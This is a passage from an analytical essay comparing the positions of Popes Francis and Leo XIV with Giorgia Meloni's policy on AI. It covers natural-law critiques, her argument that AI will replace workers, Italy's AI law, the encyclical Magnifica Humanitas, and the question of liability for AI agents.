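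The next day, Meloni (2024) told the General Assembly in *UNGA79* that she was "not so sure we should call it intelligence", because intelligence means asking questions, whereas AI answers them by processing data. Francis (2024) had raised a similar doubt on 22 June in *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, a speech to a Vatican foundation in which he asked whether we should go on calling "intelligent" something that is not.

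The timing suggests that Francis may have influenced Meloni, since her messages of March, April and May do not question the word "intelligence". But computer scientists and philosophers had objected to the word for decades, and the two speakers had different reasons, so the resemblance does not establish influence. Francis feared that misusing so human a word might already be a surrender to technocratic power. Meloni moved directly to the replacement argument and its effects on jobs and wealth.

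She did not mention Francis, the Rome Call or algorethics in either speech, although a year earlier she had urged the same assembly to put algorethics into practice. She also left out autonomous weapons, although she spoke on 24 September about Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon. Her account of global governance had become more like a government programme that had to balance innovation, rights, labour, intellectual property, freedom of expression and democracy. On the same trip she met Elon Musk and the heads of Google and OpenAI. Meloni (2024), in *UNGA*, told reporters that they discussed the governance of AI and more investment in Italy.

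### Consensus and natural law

Some Catholics thought Francis had conceded too much. In *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("a missed opportunity"), published the day after the speech in the conservative Catholic daily *La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana*, Fontana (2024) complained that Francis had based everything on a consensus whose foundations he never explained, and had lamented the loss of the idea of the human person without saying what the Church means by it. Fontana thought this would have been adequate from a politician, but expected more from a pope.

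Fontana found natural law missing from Francis's speech. This is the doctrine that human nature contains unchanging moral rules that reason can discover. Fontana argued that natural law gives people of different beliefs a common "grammar", and that without it agreement is only a convergence of opinions or, worse, of interests. He contrasted Francis with Benedict XVI, who in 2009 had written about technology in terms of a moral law that God inscribes in the human heart.

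Fontana exaggerated when he wrote that Francis never spoke of God. In the speech as delivered, Francis said that God gave people their creative potential, and he cited both Exodus and Genesis. Fontana's claim is more accurate for the ethical section, where Francis appealed to human dignity without giving the Church's religious reason for it. He pointed to a Vatican declaration on the subject only in a footnote.

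One argument for Francis's approach is that he wanted action from an audience that included a Hindu prime minister, several Muslim heads of state and some secular Europeans. People can often agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it holds. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who himself defended natural law, observed in the 1940s that people with opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of human rights as long as nobody asked them why. The Rome Call works the same way and has won support from Jewish and Muslim representatives as well as companies.

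Natural law appeals to reason, so in principle it is also open to non-Catholics, but many of them associate it with particular conclusions. Catholic News Agency notes its prominent role in recent disputes over abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage. Those disputes make it an unpromising basis for agreement on AI. The idea has nevertheless regained papal favour, and Leo XIV has since recommended it to politicians as "an element that unites everyone".

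The G7 text gives Fontana some support. All the leaders could accept "human-centered" AI, and their agreement ended when Francis asked them to give up and ban a class of weapons. But there is little reason to think an appeal to natural law would have persuaded them to do so. Francis based his demand on a moral absolute, that no machine should ever choose to kill, rather than on consensus. He expected others to recognise this absolute, as a defender of natural law would.

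### What each side gained

When Meloni announced the visit, she said it "brings prestige to our nation" and to the whole G7. The Associated Press reported that she had invited Francis knowing the potential impact of his "star power and moral authority". A sympathetic article in The Conservative, *Pope Francis’ Lesson and Challenges on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), called his appearance "an important success for President Meloni".

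*As Pope makes G-7 debut, a spat unfolds over LGBTQ rights*, a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax, suggested that the "touch of the sacred" had rubbed off on Meloni, who had made traditional values part of her brand. Behind the scenes, Italy was pressing the other governments to remove references to abortion from the final statement and weaken the wording on LGBTQ rights. The Americans and others resisted on abortion, and the leaders compromised by reaffirming the previous year's commitments without using the word. The report does not show that Meloni invited Francis to help with this effort, and he spoke about AI.

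Lanzavecchia thought Meloni also had a strategic aim, which was for the G7 to bring its approach to AI, with a "Catholic" ethical backbone, to Africa and the rest of the global South before China could export its own. This aim is in tension with her promise not to set the West against the rest of the world, though she would presumably answer that she was offering a partnership. The G7 leaders welcomed an Italian project of this kind, a hub run with the UN Development Programme to support AI in developing countries.

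Francis was the first pope to address a G7 summit, and he used the speech to explain algorethics to heads of government. In his peace message for 1 January 2024 he had called for a binding international treaty on AI, but the Associated Press noted that he did not explicitly repeat the call in Puglia. John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group in Toronto, compared the summit's star power with that of Gleneagles in 2005, when the leaders agreed to cancel $40 billion of poor countries' debt. Francis had no public campaign behind him like the vast one that preceded Gleneagles.

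A commentator in Il Sussidiario doubted that the invitation was worth much to the Church. He argued that the G7 no longer brings together the world's most powerful countries, and that with two wars under way it was "reductive" to ask a pope who had worked so hard for peace to talk about a technical subject. The Vatican's programme for the day is a partial answer to this, because it lists ten private meetings around the session in which Francis could raise whatever he liked. They included one with Zelensky before the speech and others with Biden, Modi and Erdoğan after it.

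## The dignity of work and the exchange with Pope Leo XIV

In Puglia, Francis hardly mentioned jobs, although work is the oldest subject in Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV, who succeeded him in May 2025, made work central to what the Church says about AI. By then Meloni had been warning about AI and employment for two years, and she quickly pointed out the common ground.

### Labour before capital

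In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII rejected the view, held by many employers, that any wage was fair if the worker had agreed to it. He argued that a man who accepts a bad wage for fear of something worse has not agreed freely, and that pay must at least support a thrifty worker. He defended private property against the socialists, but he also defended workers' associations and wanted the state to protect people too poor to protect themselves.

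In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that work gets its dignity from the person who does it rather than from what it produces, so a street sweeper's work has the same dignity as a surgeon's. He concluded that work exists for the person, and that labour comes before capital. Capital includes machines, which earlier workers made and which should remain tools for later ones. A firm may buy machines and profit from them, but it puts capital before labour if it treats its workers as merely a cost of running the machines.

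John Paul II, writing when automation was already spreading, called technology an ally that becomes almost an enemy when it takes away people's jobs or takes the satisfaction and responsibility out of the jobs they keep.

### The call of May 2025

As Gatto (2026) recounts in *Magnifica Humanitas (MH)*, the new pope first considered the name Augustine. He told the cardinals that he had chosen Leo mainly because of Leo XIII and *Rerum Novarum*. He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to AI, which posed new challenges to defending human dignity, justice and work.

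Meloni spoke to Pope Leo by telephone on 15 May 2025, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. According to Decode39's *Meloni pledges ethical AI alliance with Pope Leo XIV*, she renewed Italy's commitment to work with the Holy See on ethical, human-centred AI and cited his remarks to the cardinals about dignity, justice and work. Her concern about jobs cannot have come from him, since she had raised it at the UN in 2023, but he linked AI to work as directly as she did.

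The following month, a two-day AI conference met at the headquarters of Italy's enterprise ministry and at the Vatican. In his *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025), Leo repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and said that tools take much of their ethical force from their users' intentions. This was close to Meloni's description of AI as a multiplier.

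### Testing the replacement argument

Meloni gave her clearest statement of the replacement argument on 9 September 2026, in a video message to *Forum*, a courtroom show on the television channel Canale 5. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* quotes her as saying that this revolution, unlike all the others, replaces people in the intellect instead of in physical work. She said it could sweep away tens of millions of jobs and concentrate wealth in ever fewer hands. Together with what she had said at the UN, and with one unstated premise added (the fourth), the argument is:

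1. Earlier machines extended human abilities or replaced physical labour.
2. The workers they displaced could move into jobs that required the intellect.
3. AI replaces the intellect.
4. No other kind of work could employ most of the people AI displaces.
5. Therefore, unless governments act, many people will have no work, and the owners of AI will collect the income that used to go to wages.

The claim about earlier machines is false as it stands, because machines took over mental work long before generative AI. Electronic machines replaced the people who did calculations for a living, whose job title was "computer". Word processors later replaced most typing pools, and accounting software took over much of bookkeeping.

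The argument still holds as a claim about degree. Older programs followed rules that a programmer had written out, so they could add up a firm's accounts but not advise its owner. Displaced clerks could move to tasks that nobody knew how to reduce to rules, such as drafting, advising and negotiating. Generative AI learns from examples and can do many of those tasks too. It therefore threatens a much larger share of mental work than earlier computers did, including some of the jobs that displaced workers used to move into.

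That does not prove that workers will find no other work. Some could move into care, building or repair, where employers still need people's hands or presence. Cheaper services can also create demand. American banks employed more tellers for decades after cash machines arrived, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But tellers kept their jobs because they could still do work that the machines could not, and AI may leave less of that work. A new job may also pay less, as care work would for a former accountant. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about middle-class pay than as a prediction that masses of people will have no useful work.

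Meloni's claim was also a forecast when she made it. In a video message for 1 May 2025, published by her party, Fratelli d'Italia, she celebrated record employment and more than a million new jobs since she took office. The concern about wealth does not depend on a contrast between muscle and intellect, because a power loom could also move income from weavers to mill owners.

### From the argument to the law

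Italy's parliament passed a national AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. It calls for an "anthropocentric" (human-centred) use of AI. AI in the workplace must serve to improve working conditions and may not violate human dignity, and employers must tell workers when they use it. Members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and accountants, may use AI only to support their work. Their own intellectual contribution must prevail, and they must tell clients which systems they use. Judges must still make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence themselves.

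The rule for the professions is the closest Italy has come to writing the replacement argument into law, since it forbids professionals to leave most of the thinking to AI. But it is hard to enforce, because a lawyer who signs twenty AI drafts a day can always claim to have thought about each one. It also does nothing for call-centre employees, who have a right to know about the software but no guarantee that people will still do most of the work.

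The law does not oblige employers to retrain the people they replace or to share the gains with them. It also makes two government agencies responsible for supervision, although Italy's data protection authority had told parliament in 2024 that the role required independence and had proposed itself for it.

The labour ministry has added guidelines, which its *Report finale della consultazione* (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025) describes as practical tools and recommendations for "anthropocentric" AI at work. The version the ministry adopted by decree in December 2025 has chapters on training and on incentives for firms that adopt AI (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025).

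The law also created an observatory on AI and work at the ministry. Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026) reports that Benanti was to lead it, and that the minister, Marina Calderone, would sign the appointments the following Monday. The post would be much closer to Meloni's main concern than his commission on information. According to Certifico, a website on technical regulation, the observatory monitors jobs, skills and rights and reports every year. It also has an ethics commission meant to stop AI from reducing work to "a digital trace". The observatory's role is to monitor and advise, and an employer could ignore its findings.

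Calderone spoke on 27 February 2026 at a conference on AI and work, to which Meloni sent a written message. Decode39's *PM Meloni* reports that she repeated her warning from Seoul about "useless" workers and a declining middle class. 9colonne lists her remedies as training, better jobs and rules on matters such as transparency and discrimination. Training is an odd answer to a machine that replaces the intellect, because the machine may soon acquire the new skills too. It makes more sense if AI replaces only some mental work, which is the more defensible version of her argument.

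### Leo's encyclical

Leo signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, a year to the day after the call. The next day he set up a Vatican commission on AI, as the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) notes in *"Magnifica Humanitas". Il Vaticano e l'algoritmo*.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, shares Meloni's fear of unemployment. He calls the fear of rapid job loss legitimate in some places, and he sees a specialised few earning very high pay while wages fall for many. But he is equally concerned about people who keep their jobs. AI can strip them of skills, put them under automated surveillance and force them to work at the machine's pace. The replacement argument does not cover this harm, because a warehouse worker whom an algorithm times all day still has a job.

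His remedies are also more demanding than Italy's law. Leo wants every introduction of AI at work to come with "verifiable measures" to protect jobs, retraining and workers' participation. He asks for taxes that take more from those with greater resources, and he rejects the idea that an economy should create wealth and leave politicians to distribute it afterwards.

Some Catholics found this part of the encyclical old-fashioned. Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas* criticises Leo for falling back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", such as fair pay and unemployment. The criticism is partly right, since most of his proposals assume that there will be jobs to protect. But Leo briefly considers a society with less work. He writes that such a society must rethink the connection between work and citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part in it. Meloni's warnings about "useless"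 workers raise the same problem, and her training programme does not address it.

Leo's concern with power goes well beyond the distribution of income. He argues that private companies control the platforms, data and computing power, and so decide who gets access and on what terms. He wants society to manage data as a shared good. He also writes that making AI more moral solves little if only a few people decide what counts as moral. This seriously challenges algorethics in its narrow sense, because Benanti's tables of values could work perfectly and still contain only the values of the company that wrote them.

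Leo demands that the world "disarm" AI. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he compared this to nuclear disarmament and said that AI must be freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death" (Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026)). Beyond weapons, disarming AI in the encyclical means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance, and breaking up monopoly control. Leo says it does not mean rejecting the technology.

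By this time Leo had also moved away from seeing AI as a tool that takes its morality from its users. He writes that a system that treats some lives as less worthy already has the wrong criteria built in, however well people use it. Meloni has moved some way in the same direction. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, she described a choice in her message to *Forum* between innovation that serves people and innovation that ends up conditioning them, which implies that technology is not just a neutral multiplier. She did not attribute the distinction to Leo, but *Ia, Meloni “Al centro dell’azione di governo* (Savonanews, 2026) reports that she recalled Francis's "historic presence" at the G7 in the same message.

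### Evian and Padua

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three weeks after Leo presented the encyclical. Bishops' conferences had appealed to them beforehand to govern AI well, as Santucci (2026) reports in *L'IA arriva al G7*. According to Mirko Spadaro's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia* (2026), Meloni's speech there did not reach the Italian public until *La Stampa* printed it on 14 September.

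*Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026), in the right-wing daily Secolo d'Italia, reports that Meloni raised three problems: jobs, responsibility for autonomous agents, and digital identity. It adds that she began with an experiment to show how hard it has become to tell a person from a machine. She asked for a "moral compass", which she called technological humanism. Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026) summarises her proposal as global standards to protect work, privacy and human sovereignty.

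Little of this vocabulary is distinctively Catholic. INAPP, an Italian public research institute, had already called for a new humanism of work and digital technology in its policy brief *Per un nuovo umanesimo digitale e del lavoro* (2024). At Evian, Narendra Modi, India's Hindu prime minister, asked for "human-centric" AI that protects human dignity, according to ThePrint's *‘AI must empower people, protect human dignity’* (2026).

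Meloni's speech in Padua on 2 July is a harder case. She told the congress of the UIL, one of Italy's three main trade union confederations, that work is more than a source of income and is also "dignity, identity, participation in the life of the community", as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Leo's encyclical, published less than six weeks earlier, contains a very similar sentence, taken from the American bishops, in which work is "not merely a source of income" but a sphere where people form their identity. Elsewhere in the encyclical, Leo describes work as a way of contributing to the community.

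The wording and timing make it possible that Leo influenced Meloni, but she credited nobody in the reported passage and had been talking about identity since long before his election. The rest of what she said was familiar to any Italian audience, because the constitution's first article founds the Republic on work. In March, President Sergio Mattarella had described work as an affirmation of human dignity and a source of national cohesion in *Messaggio Presidente Mattarella* (2026). This civic view of work also has Catholic sources, since Catholics helped to write the constitution and Mattarella is a former Christian Democrat. In *Dignity of Work*, Bell, a professor of labour law in Dublin, writes that Leo's ideas on work "resonate strongly" with secular ones.

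Their meanings also differ slightly. Leo writes that work "expresses and enhances" dignity, which people have whether or not they work, while Meloni said that work is dignity. Taken literally, her statement would mean that people lose some of their dignity when they lose their jobs, which Catholic teaching denies. She was probably speaking loosely to a hall of trade unionists.

In Padua she also took up the question that Latella had accused her of avoiding in 2023. She said that AI agents keep working towards a goal after the user stops giving instructions, involve other agents, and observe only the limits that someone has specified. If they cause damage, she asked, is the person who gave the command at fault, or the platform, or the programmer? She said that nobody could answer this today, and that a state under the rule of law cannot allow power without responsibility.

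"Nobody" is an exaggeration, since in 2024 the EU adopted a directive that makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective software, including AI. The difficult case is an agent that works as designed and does harm that its instructions did not rule out. Leo proposes defining responsibility at every stage, from design to use, so that someone must always justify a decision and repair the harm. Meloni did not offer an answer of her own, but said she had put the question to the heads of the main AI companies and to the G7, and would do so again.

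### The middle class, Italian firms and sovereignty

Meloni usually describes the middle class as the victim of AI. Leo starts with the poor, including the "hidden, often exploited workers" who keep AI systems running and people in regions where badly paid labour drives emigration. A government could share both concerns, but its spending would depend on which it put first.

Meloni's view of welfare is also conservative, though Leo partly agrees with her. In a message to a labour festival in Bologna, published by the Quotidiano di Ragusa, she criticised the citizens' income, an anti-poverty benefit introduced in 2019. She called it a failed system that neither lifted people out of poverty nor helped them back to work. Leo writes that financial help cannot be the only response to poverty, because the goal is for people to live by their own work. But he also calls for "progressive redistribution"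 and new rights to essential goods. Meloni asked in Padua how to ensure that wealth continues to be distributed. The question is urgent by her own argument, since training cannot support people for whom no jobs exist.

In October 2026 Meloni told a business forum at Varignana, near Bologna, that the "Italian way" meant AI that serves people and firms without replacing them (Zazoom's *Meloni indica la via italiana all’Intelligenza artificiale* (2026)). This treats workers and companies as facing the same threat, but companies usually decide whether to replace workers, and AI that serves a company may do so by eliminating a worker's job. John Paul II would put labour first in such a conflict. Leo praises business as a vocation when it creates dignified jobs, and says higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing them.

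Sovereignty is the most recognisably national-conservative of her themes. Her government wants Italy to depend less on foreign technology, and the day before the February conference it presented a plan to bring AI rapidly into the armed forces, with "technological sovereignty" among its principles. The plan is hard to reconcile with disarming AI in Leo's sense, even though it also promises human control. EZA, a European workers' network, highlights Leo's claim that algorithms, platforms and data should be goods for everyone. An Italian monopoly would satisfy the demand for sovereignty without making them so. But Leo also wants AI to reflect many cultures and wants communities to keep control over their own choices, so he could welcome Italian systems that reduced the power of a few foreign companies.

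In the encyclical, Leo also calls the family, founded on the union of a man and a woman, the "first natural society", and warns that unemployment and insecure work are destroying its foundations. Meloni praised John Paul II in 2020 for much the same idea of the family. Leo's argument would suit her well because it would connect the family, her oldest political cause, to her fears about AI more directly than arguments about the middle class or Italian firms do.
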